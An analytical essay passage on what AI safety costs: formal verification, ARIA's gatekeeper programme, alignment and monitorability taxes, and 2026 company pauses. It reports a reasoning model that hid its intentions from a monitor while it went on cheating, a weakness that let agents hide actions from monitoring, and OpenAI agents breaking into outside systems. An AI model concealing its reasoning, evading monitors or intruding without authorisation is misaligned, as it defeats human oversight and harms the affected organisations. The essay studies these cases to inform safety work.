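The remaining risk is in the assumptions. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, hardware, assembly code and start-up code were correct. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in common processors that let one program read another's secrets through side effects of how the chip runs instructions ahead of time. A proof about C code can't rule out that kind of attack. Even so, Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, in a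 programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA.

### A compiler and a cryptographic library

A compiler translates the source code that people write into the machine code that a processor runs. In 2011, John Regehr and co-authors at the University of Utah reported hundreds of previously unknown bugs in C compilers, which they found by generating random programs, compiling each one with several compilers and comparing the results. The developers of GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, classed 25 of the bugs as serious enough to block a release.

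CompCert, a compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and co-workers, comes with a machine-checked proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code prescribes. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for research proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), puts the effort at six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. Regehr's team spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found no wrong translations in the verified part. They also found faults in the front end, which had no proof at the time, and a gap in the description of the PowerPC processor that the proof relied on. The description left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction, so CompCert sometimes produced an instruction that the processor could not represent, which the next program in the chain rejected.

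The CompCert manual describes the speed of the compiled programs as "decent but not outstanding". On 64-bit ARM processors, they run at about 90 per cent of the speed they reach when compiled with GCC 11 at its first optimisation level, and GCC has higher levels. Most developers have stayed with GCC or other unverified compilers. But developers of safety-critical software sometimes turn off all compiler optimisations so that engineers can review the machine code by hand, which takes up the engineers' time and leaves the programs slower. A verified compiler that optimises moderately has a much better chance of competing with that practice, and Airbus has run trials of CompCert on flight-control software.

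The cryptographic library HACL* sacrificed the least speed of the three. Jean-Karim Zinzindohoué and co-authors, who presented it in 2017, proved that its code follows the published standards for several ciphers and related functions and has no memory errors. They also proved that it follows the same steps whatever the secret key is, because differences in timing can reveal a key. On 64-bit machines, HACL* was as fast as the fastest C code in two popular libraries, OpenSSL and Libsodium. It took between 1.1 and 5.7 times as long as the best hand-written assembly code.

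Mozilla shipped one of the library's functions in Firefox in November 2017, and reported that it was faster on 64-bit machines than the code it replaced. Chrome also uses verified code, from a different project, for some of the arithmetic behind its encrypted connections. A browser maker can adopt such a function without redesigning anything, because the new function takes the same inputs and gives the same outputs as the old one. By contrast, a company that replaces Linux with seL4 has to find or write everything that a microkernel leaves out.

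### Why small, stable components did well

In all three cases, the designers could say exactly what the software should do. Cryptographers had already published standards for the functions in HACL*. The rules of C, once written out mathematically, determine what a compiler should produce. seL4 had no existing specification, but the one its team wrote was only a third the size of the C code when both were in the same notation. A reader has a realistic chance of finding a mistake in a specification that is much shorter than the program.

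These components also rarely change. When the seL4 team added a system call that combined several existing ones, the programming took a day and repairing the proof took less than a week. Interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several person-months to design and build, and 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify. The worst case was a new kind of permission for replying to messages. It changed less than 5 per cent of the code but took about a person-year of proof work, because it broke rules that much of the existing proof depended on.

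An *invariant* is a statement that must stay true whatever the kernel does, such as "every reference points to an object of the right type". The seL4 team proved more than 150 of them, and each kernel operation must preserve them all. A kernel with 50 operations and 150 invariants would have 7,500 combinations to consider, and doubling both numbers would raise that to 30,000. Even if the effort grew only in proportion to the code, verifying ten million lines of C at seL4's rate would take about 23,000 person-years.

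The designers kept the effort down partly by leaving things out. The verified kernel ran on one processor with interrupts mostly disabled, and it left other programs to decide how to allocate memory. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that those programs must still be trusted, though this design means they can be verified separately.

A large language model has none of these advantages. Developers replace it often, and its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training, not from code that a programmer wrote for a reason. No short document defines the right answer to every request. Extending software verification to AI therefore requires something other than a line-by-line proof of the network.

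### Guarding a system that nobody understands

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes proving properties of the AI together with the hardware and software around it. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that this can be feasible, and that the resulting systems can compete with AI that has no guarantee. They note that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and they credit better engineering theory with since bringing the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. However, bridge engineers also gained better materials and stricter inspection over that period, so theory doesn't account for all of the improvement.

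One way to apply the idea is a *gatekeeper*, which Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI* describes as an AI system that works to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. An untrusted AI proposes an action, a plan or a program for controlling a machine. The gatekeeper searches for a proof that the proposal meets the specification in the world model. If it finds one and a simple checker confirms it, the proposal goes ahead. Otherwise, a safe fallback takes over.

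Suppose a neural network controls the flow of water into a 100-litre tank, and the specification is that the tank must never overflow. Each minute, the network requests some amount of water. A monitor reads the level and allows the request only if the level plus the requested amount is at most 100 litres. Otherwise, it closes the valve. In the world model, water enters only through the valve, so the level can't pass 100 litres in the next minute, whether the monitor allows the request or closes the valve. The same argument applies to every later minute. The proof takes a few lines and holds for a network of any size, even if its requests are chosen to make the tank overflow.

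This safety reduces performance very little, because the monitor interferes only when the tank is nearly full. People write the model and the limit in this approach, whereas the Bayesian oracle's guardrail estimates the danger from data.

A real power grid needs a subtler argument. Engineers look for a *certificate*, such as a mathematical quantity that can't rise while the system follows its model. If the quantity starts below a safe limit, it stays there. For example, the energy of a pendulum with friction can't rise unless someone pushes it. Ammann expects that for many systems nobody will be able to write a certificate by hand, but that a neural network could learn one. Checking a certificate is much easier than finding it, so neither the network that finds it nor the one that runs the grid has to be trusted.

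### The objection from the physical world

Even the proof about the tank fails if rain can get in. Andrew Dickson argued more generally in a 2024 critique, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that a proof applies to symbols, and that nobody can model the physical world in enough detail to turn it into a strong guarantee about what an AI will do there. The threats that matter most involve people, living things and whole societies. We have neither the reliable rules for how these behave nor the accurate measurements of their present state that a model would need.

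This problem is hard to avoid because the definition of Guaranteed Safe AI requires the world model to include all potential future effects relevant to the specification. Because harm is hard to define in general, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications at once, or defining harm separately for each use.

They also suggest that a model can overstate the dangers where it isn't exact. If up to two litres of rain might enter the tank each minute, the model can set the inflow from rain at two litres every minute. The monitor must then allow less water through the valve, and the tank also needs a drain, because closing the valve is no longer a sufficient fallback. Many customers would accept slightly less capacity and the cost of a drain.

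This works badly for an AI that talks to people. A cautious model of what a reader might do with chemical advice has to include both curing someone and poisoning someone. If only the worst case counts, the gatekeeper blocks nearly everything. If the model assigns probabilities, somebody has to justify them, and the proof then depends on the same uncertain judgements about people that it was supposed to replace.

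Ammann proposes a further safeguard for the model. While the AI is running, another program compares the observations with the model's predictions and raises an alarm if they disagree. In the tank example, rain would set off the alarm by raising the level while the valve was shut. This helps only if signs of the error appear before the damage is done. Extra sensors also help. If two sensors each fail once in a thousand uses, and their failures are independent, both fail once in a million. But the failures may not be independent, since a flood that destroys one sensor may well destroy the other.

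Dickson's objection is strongest against the broadest promise, a general-purpose AI that provably never harms anyone. It is much weaker for a tank, a railway signal or a network connection, where engineers already know most of what can happen. Protecting these systems is useful, but they account for a small part of what customers buy AI to do.

### What Safeguarded AI funded and changed

The largest test of these ideas has been the Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body. It has a budget of £59 million, began work in mid-2024 and is due to end in 2027. Dalrymple was its first director. The plan was to show that AI under mathematical guarantees could be useful in business and in safety-critical work. This was meant to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

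The programme had three parts, for tools, machine learning and applications. ARIA lists 22 projects on the theory behind the tools, including one led by Kosoy. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* advertised another £14.2 million for software to store and check proofs and for ways to help people review them. ARIA intended to give a non-profit £18 million for the machine learning part, to develop an AI that could use the tools. Nine teams were to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

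ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part shortly before applications for the £18 million closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had exceeded his expectations. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon gain many of the necessary abilities without a dedicated team, and that he would probably have rejected all the applicants. ARIA moved the money to the tools.

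ARIA later dropped the second phase of the applications as well. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the first phase was meant to lead to a safer way of offering AI than general-purpose chat. The programme was based on the assumption that companies might keep high-risk AI from the public, which ARIA says events have disproved. Existing projects could continue. One project's team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is working with companies to test the results.

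Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, also gives a political reason. In the revised plan of May 2026, she judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI built by others. In Kokotajlo's terms, ARIA's safe AI was going to lose on date, and too few governments and companies seemed willing to wait for it. This is one programme's judgement about one design, but it carries some weight because the programme's founders had good reason to want the original plan to succeed.

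ARIA chose cybersecurity as its new focus partly because the specification is easier to write there. A remote attacker can only send data to a computer and exploit what its code does in response. ARIA argues that engineers can in principle describe every such behaviour and prove that the code stays within safe limits, which would leave the attacker nothing to exploit. The argument does not cover attacks that deceive an employee, tamper with a supplier or exploit a badly configured system. ARIA estimates that the remaining, purely technical attacks account for only 30 to 40 per cent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.

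The programme is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from software for containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The containment project is closest to the original purpose, because it would put a verified barrier around an AI without proving anything about the AI itself. ARIA is still developing its tools, which it will release for anyone to use, but it has not produced the general gatekeeper promised in the first plan.

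### Whether AI makes proofs cheap

The new strategy depends on AI to write the proofs. A proof checker rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it, so developers can use an AI for this work without trusting it. Dalrymple adds that shortcuts are harder for a model to find during training with a proof checker than with ordinary tests, because a proof must cover every case, not only those a tester thought of.

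Recent results are encouraging. ARIA's call for proposals cites a 2025 benchmark with 12,504 specifications, for each of which language models had to write a program and a proof that the program met it. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny uses an automatic solver for much of the reasoning, while Lean usually needs a more explicit proof, which probably explains part of the difference.

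Those tasks are much smaller than an operating system, but AI has since helped with larger programs. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter about the programme in SoTA Letters, Ammann describes work in 2026 by the organisation that develops Lean. The organisation used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a very widely used file-compression program, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

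In the same letter, Ammann cites AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in Lean. That result shows that AI can find difficult proofs, but it is weaker evidence about safety, because mathematicians start with precise definitions, which engineers usually lack when trying to prove that a product is safe.

ARIA expects proofs to cost money, and allows each team an average of up to £200,000 for computing in every eight-week cycle. At £120,000 a year each, a team's four members would cost about £74,000 over the same period. The computing may still be worth the money if it replaces years of expert labour, which the projects are meant to test.

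Cheaper proofs would reduce the relative cost of building verified software only if the cost of proving fell faster than the cost of programming, which is also falling. Ammann cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line scientific program on its own, a job estimated to take people 2 to 17 weeks. If AI cut the cost of both code and proof to a tenth, a verified program that cost twice as much as its rival would still cost twice as much, though the difference in pounds might be too small to matter.

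Making proofs easier to produce also does nothing to correct a bad specification. Suppose a developer specifies a sorting program by requiring only that its output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and an AI could correctly prove that it does. The theorem about zlib has a similar gap, since a program that stored every file without compressing it would also return the original. Anyone who knows what compression is for will notice this at once, but a missing condition in a specification for a hospital or a power grid may go unnoticed.

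The seL4 figures suggest how much work would remain if AI did the proofs. Without the 20 person-years of proof, the kernel and its specifications would have taken less than three person-years, which is below the cost model's estimate for an unverified kernel. The team spent about four person-months on the main specification, but the first stage of the proof led to some 300 changes to that specification and 200 to a more detailed one. About half of these changes concerned faults in the design or its algorithms. The team learned what it should have specified by working on the proof, so an AI that takes over that work will have to report such faults to people instead of quietly adjusting the specification until a proof succeeds.

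Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. The programme is paying for tools to help people examine both. It also plans to have an independent team attack each project's software in the seventh week of every cycle, because a specification may be incomplete or omit a realistic kind of attack. The first projects were due to start on 1 September 2026, so the first attacks would take place in mid-October.

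## What safety has cost in deployed AI, and who has paid

The AI models that companies sell have no safety proof, so the cost of making them safer is only indirect evidence about provably safe designs. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, or paying for a monitor, reduces the risk by an unknown amount. A proof would give a more definite assurance, and a developer might pay more for it. But the costs companies have already accepted give some idea of how large an alignment tax they will bear while rivals are close behind.

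### Early measurements

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Amanda Askell and co-authors with the first study of the alignment tax. In 2021, this team at Anthropic put sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant before the user's text, and also trained models to behave as if the samples were there. Small models then scored worse on some tests, but the largest, with 52 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), lost little or nothing.

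A year later, Long Ouyang and co-authors at OpenAI reported a clearer loss of performance in InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People ranked sample answers, a second model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning trained GPT-3 to write answers that the second model scored highly. People preferred the new model's answers to GPT-3's, but it did worse at answering questions about a passage, choosing a sensible continuation for a description of everyday events, and translating French into English.

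A stronger penalty for departing from the starting model did not recover the lost scores. Ouyang and co-authors had more success when they also trained the model to keep predicting GPT-3's original training text during reinforcement learning. This made the drops in score smaller and lifted the model above GPT-3 at choosing continuations, though it still trailed GPT-3 on reading and translation. For the largest model, this training used only about 1.6 per cent as much computing as GPT-3's original training, not counting the work of the people who ranked the answers.

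*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Lin and co-authors in which training on human preferences again reduced ability in translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. Of the remedies they compared, *model merging* worked best, though a slight loss remained. It averages the parameters of different versions of a network, so a parameter that was 0.2 before the training and 0.6 after it might become 0.4 in the merged network.

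### The tax on reasoning

Safety training can interfere with the chain of reasoning that newer models write out before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang et al., 2025) studied models that received safety training after they had learned to reason. Learning to reason had made the models less safe. The safety training restored much of the lost safety but lowered their accuracy on three reasoning tests.

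How much accuracy the models lost depended on the safety examples. Huang and colleagues used two sets: DirectRefusal, which teaches a model to refuse outright, and SafeChain, which a DeepSeek reasoning model had generated. DirectRefusal made the models safer than SafeChain did but reduced their accuracy more. Huang and colleagues suspected that examples resembling a model's own writing would do less damage, so they checked SafeChain's effect on a smaller model from the DeepSeek family. In that model, SafeChain also reduced harmful answers by less than it did in other models, so the trade-off remained.

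Researchers have since tried to reduce this tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax* lists one method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training, and another that gives the model examples designed to activate what it already knows about safety. It also cites evidence that safety examples with shorter reasoning give a better trade-off. *SAVeR²* (2026) proposes a three-stage method. The model first learns to reason about safety, researchers then select training examples of moderate difficulty, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that meet criteria a program can check. The paper claims that this makes a model safer without reducing its general ability.

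*SAVeR²* defines the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score. If safety training lowers the score from 80 to 76, the tax is four points. If it rises to 83, the tax is zero. This definition is convenient for comparing training methods, but it leaves out extra computing, delay and the answers that customers don't get because the model refuses, so a method can add all three and still have a tax of zero.

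### Keeping reasoning readable

A model's written reasoning is useful for safety because a person or another AI can read it and notice a bad plan. In 2025, Bowen Baker and co-authors at OpenAI showed that a second model could catch a reasoning model cheating on programming tasks this way. When they penalised the model for writing about cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and often went on cheating. The researchers recommended that developers avoid strong training pressure on the reasoning, even if they lose some improvement in the model, and called this loss a "monitorability tax".

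*Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), by Guan and co-authors at OpenAI, describes another form of this tax. A small model that reasons for a long time can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and a monitor can usually learn more from the small model's reasoning. But the small model uses more computing in total. There seems to be no general figure for how much more, and the amount probably varies a good deal between tasks.

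Monitoring also requires extra computing. OpenAI estimates that its system adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Small classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can read. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes.

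If the monitored work made up half the computing a company uses to run its models, the tax on the total would be 10 per cent. Leike thought a tax of that size could be prohibitive in a market where customers can easily switch suppliers. OpenAI introduced the system mainly for training, evaluation and internal use, where no customer can switch, so its acceptance of a 20 per cent tax there doesn't contradict him.

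That spending still left gaps in monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had since fixed every such weakness in its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this.

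Developers could also have to give up more capability for safety in the future. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expects that monitoring may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* (2026). A company that wanted to keep its models readable might then have to reject a better design. Anthropic already checks major algorithmic advances for safety and ease of monitoring before it uses them in training, and would end up with a less capable model if it rejected one.

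### Whether the tax can be negative

Some forms of alignment have made models more useful. After a small amount of alignment training, an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters gave answers that people preferred to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and co-authors at Anthropic found that training on human preferences made small models do worse on many standard tests. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better after the training when given no worked examples, and about as well as before when given some.

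Companies have a selfish reason to adopt a technique that improves both safety and performance, because a company that refused to use it would fall behind. If the technique improved safety but left performance unchanged, a careless developer would lose nothing by using the unsafe method.

One objection is that these comparisons mix training a model to follow instructions, which makes it more useful and perhaps more dangerous, with training it to refuse some of them, which makes it safer. To measure how much usefulness a model loses to safety training alone, a developer would have to compare the finished model with one trained only to be helpful. That model could do everything the finished model does and also answer the questions the finished model refuses. By that comparison, every refusal makes the finished model less useful to the person who wanted the answer. A model also takes slightly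 longer to decide if it considers whether an action is right as well as whether it will work.

The burden at run time can be small, though. In early 2025, Mrinank Sharma and co-authors at Anthropic tested classifiers that check both what users ask a model and what it writes, to stop *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous help. In an automated test, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. They made the model refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic and used 23.7 per cent more computing. A version from January 2026 screened all traffic with classifiers that need little computing and sent only suspicious conversations to ones that need more. It refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic.

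A negative tax on one safety technique doesn't make safe AI easier to build than dangerous AI. Safety research could improve the average product while the quickest route to a very powerful system still left safety out. Nearly all the evidence for a negative tax is about individual techniques, but a developer choosing between whole designs needs to know whether the safe design is easier to build than the dangerous one.

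That evidence also has little bearing on the ideal designs. InstructGPT improved by learning what people wanted. The pessimistic agent, the quantilizer and the Bayesian guardrail are safe because they hold back from actions that would otherwise look best, so their safety rules work more like refusals. They could still lose little performance if they rarely had to hold back, but nobody has shown this for a general agent.

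### What companies have given up alone

Delay is harder to express as a percentage, but it shows more directly what a company will sacrifice. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more capable. Until February 2026, the policy included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

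The new rule resembles Hubinger's idea of training competitiveness, under which a team can give up part of its lead for safety, but not all of it. Under the rule, the company would no longer accept delays for safety when the race was closest, which may be when caution matters most.

That August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Help Net Security reports that many smaller jobs had to wait until engineers could move them to more secure systems, and that OpenAI described the costs and delays to its research as significant. Brockman said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive.

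A second pause began in September and lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October. It had also decided against the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026) lists this decision under 28 September and attributes it to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI gave up more by withholding the model than it did in either pause, because it had already paid to develop it. But it could still sell its earlier models, so it lost only the benefit of an upgrade.

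OpenAI made these decisions after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Those organisations had borne some of the harm from inadequate safety without choosing to. OpenAI had reasons besides safety to act, including its reputation and the risk of lawsuits and regulation, so the pauses don't show that it would make the same sacrifices before anything had gone wrong.

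Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model is better evidence of that. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced that *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large collection of data, would start in January instead of November. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

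A six-week delay is substantial because, as Amodei points out, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If the nearest rival were three months behind, Anthropic would give up almost half its lead. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* (2026) reports that the company had also postponed the launch of some models and the full internal use of another, and might extend the six weeks if the safety work wasn't going well. But smaller-scale research continued, so the company lost less than six weeks of progress.

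Anthropic could also afford to wait. It had sold shares to the public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest such sale on record. Its new shareholders now bear part of any revenue loss from the delay. A smaller company that needed its next model to stay in business might not be able to wait.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, accepts in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't. He also considers its safety standards badly inadequate. The companies talked about slowing down, but OpenAI, Anthropic and others continued to release advanced systems,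 according to a Washington Post report cited in the Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* (2026).

### What they would give up together

A company that slows down alone bears all the losses and may just hand its lead to someone less careful. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole field.

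Amodei took up the idea on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for AI models' abilities to improve more slowly so that safety work could keep up. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote a few days later that slowing down would be well worth it and that competition did not justify recklessness. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* (2026) reports that OpenAI now prepares a *safety case*, an explicit argument that the work is safe enough, before any reinforcement learning that it expects to make a model much more capable. A safety case is far weaker than a proof, but like a proof, it has to be ready before the training starts.

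The companies' first shared commitment was to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic has begun to do this, and OpenAI has promised to follow. This costs little compared with a delay. In early December, each company was still deciding for itself how long to wait.

Antitrust law gives American companies one reason to hesitate before agreeing to slow AI development together. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026) warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or innovation, which may violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. An existing law on cooperative research offers only partial protection, so the law firm advises companies to involve the government and suggests that Congress may need to create an exemption.

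In November, both companies asked for common rules. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first limit would depend on how reliably developers can monitor their models. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for shared standards, which would let a developer be careful without falling behind competitors.

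Shared rules could produce much longer delays than Anthropic will try alone. The company will test a 14-day wait before it uses an advanced new model to help improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long. He also thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches what he calls critical levels could reduce the risk substantially, if developers spent it on alignment. Anthropic has accepted six weeks of delay so far. Gaining a full year would take eight or nine such delays, and rivals would have to slow down too, because otherwise they would reach those levels first.

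### The distance to the ideal designs

Developers have accepted roughly a fifth more computing for part of their work, and delays of between 11 days and about six weeks. The guardrail in Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI would add at least 200 per cent to computing, ten times the proportion OpenAI adds for monitoring. The seL4 team expected a second verified kernel to take 100 per cent more effort than an unverified one. Both increases are larger than any the AI companies have reported accepting, but not impossibly large. AIXItl would need more computing than any company or group of companies could supply.

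The losses also differ in how long they last. A pause ends, and a company can improve its monitoring or reduce it if it proves too expensive. Customers eventually get a model with nearly all its abilities, though it refuses some requests. A quantilizer or a very pessimistic agent, by contrast, would remain less inventive for as long as anyone used it. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest a developer has come to giving up ability for safety, and even then the company could hope to release the model or a successor after more work.

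A safe design that used 20 per cent more computing and took six weeks longer to build would be within what developers have already accepted. The monitor on the water tank would easily meet that standard, and a verified replacement for an existing component might too. No general-purpose agent with a safety proof is close to meeting it. A design that cost twice as much to run, or arrived a year late, would need customers who valued the proof enough to accept the extra cost or delay, or rules that imposed the same burden on its competitors.

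## Is theory-first research worth doing if its designs would lose?

A general-purpose agent with a safety proof would cost far more than AI companies have been willing to pay for safety so far. Theory-first research may still be worth doing, because its value doesn't depend entirely on whether developers would use the result. People may learn something from an algorithm that nobody can run, the alternatives may also have trouble competing, and governments may slow the competition down. Researchers have argued about these possibilities for years, mostly without experiments that could settle them.

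### Perfect chess

Eliezer Yudkowsky defends *unbounded analysis*, which means solving a problem as if computing power were unlimited, to find out what a solution is. His main example is chess. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly. It follows every legal sequence of moves to the end of the game, marks each final position as a win, a draw or a loss for White, and works backwards. If it is White's turn and at least one move leads to a win for White, the current position is also a win for White. The search always finishes because a game ends in a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

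Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games of chess. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need more than 10¹⁰³ years. So he also described a practical program, which looks a few moves ahead and judges the positions it reaches by measures such as the number of pieces left. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later, in 1997.

Programmers needed several new ideas in between, including *alpha-beta pruning*. Suppose White has found a move that guarantees a draw and is now considering a second move. If the program finds a winning reply for Black to the second move, it can ignore Black's other replies, because White already has a better option. With 35 legal moves per turn, a full search of eight turns examines about 2.3 trillion final positions. If the program happens to try the best moves first, pruning reduces this to about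 3 million. Pruning always gives the same answer as the full search, and programmers could prove this because they already had an exact definition of the right answer.

Yudkowsky contrasts Shannon with Edgar Allan Poe, who wrote in 1836 about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. Poe correctly concluded that it had a person inside, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas a chess player's next move depends on what the opponent does. Poe noticed what makes chess difficult but didn't think of a search that covers every choice the opponent could make. Yudkowsky thinks alignment researchers are in a similar position. Even with an impossibly large computer, they couldn't write a safe and beneficial program, which he takes to mean that they don't yet understand what they are trying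 to build.

johnswentworth (2020), in *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, uses the same idea to decide which problems deserve attention. Someone driving from New York to Los Angeles doesn't plan the route around petrol stations, because they are everywhere, but the driver of an electric car may have to plan around charging points. Computing power and data are becoming more plentiful, so researchers should concentrate on whatever would still be difficult with unlimited amounts of both. Turning what people want into a question that a perfect predictor could answer is one candidate.

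The commenter John Maxwell objected that some problems might arise only with unlimited computing power. For example, an agent that considers every possible program, as AIXI does, would consider some that simulate intelligent beings, and those beings might try to manipulate its predictions. johnswentworth replied that researchers who assume unlimited computing power don't have to use it that way. Any practical solution would also work on an unlimited computer, so removing the limit can't make the problem harder.

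That is correct, but removing the limit on computing can make the problem misleadingly easy. An agent with unlimited computing can calculate the best gamble in a world with traps, but for a real agent that calculation is NP-hard. A real agent also can't simulate all the people around it. Someone who studied only the difficulties that remain with unlimited computing would overlook both of these problems.

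Theorists can also use ideal agents to rule out methods. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, proposes that if a method is inefficient even for ideal agents, developers should avoid it for real ones, which may malfunction or refuse to cooperate. Such a result is useful whether or not anyone builds the ideal agent. It is less decisive when the inefficiency appears only in the worst case, since neural networks often learn things that are infeasible in general according to worst-case theorems.

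### Errors that nobody can test for

Yudkowsky concedes that unbounded analysis has a serious disadvantage. Because nobody can run the program, mistakes that a test would expose can go unnoticed for a long time.

One such mistake is to name something that nobody knows how to calculate. An author could write a paper about a chess program that always plays the move with the greatest "ideal goodness", use a Greek letter for ideal goodness, and prove theorems about it. But a programmer would not know how to make the program choose a move. Yudkowsky's test is whether the author could write out the whole program, given a computer large enough to run it.

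Researchers can also assume away the part they wanted to understand. MIRI studied an agent that builds a successor and wants it to keep the original agent's goals. With unlimited computing power, the first agent could simulate everything the successor would ever do. But the first agent would then have to be larger than the successor, so it couldn't approve one more capable than itself, which is the case people worry about. The researchers therefore required the agent to approve its successor without predicting the successor's exact actions, for example by proving that every action the successor takes will serve a certain goal. They worked on the problem on paper for about nine years before anyone tried to demonstrate part of it in code, and they still had no satisfactory solution by then.

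Yudkowsky suggests researchers should be suspicious if a paper is too easy to write. This is sensible advice, but it is a much weaker check than a failed test because it relies on the researcher's own judgement.

Chess is also an unusually favourable example. Its rules define winning exactly, whereas nobody has an exact definition of a good outcome for humanity. And engineers have built programs that recognise faces and translate languages without first specifying a perfect version. Shannon's work makes it plausible that an impractical algorithm can lead to a practical one, but we can't infer from it how often this happens. A 47-year gap would also be too long if dangerous AI were ten years away.

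### Principled and messy AI

In 2017 Jessica Taylor, who designed the quantilizer, described a long-running disagreement between Paul Christiano and several MIRI researchers, including Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Christiano wanted to align "messy" AI, the kind developers find by training or brute-force search. The MIRI researchers wanted to design AI from principles, as a statistician might derive a method from probability theory. Both sides thought that a highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to gain power and deceive its operators.

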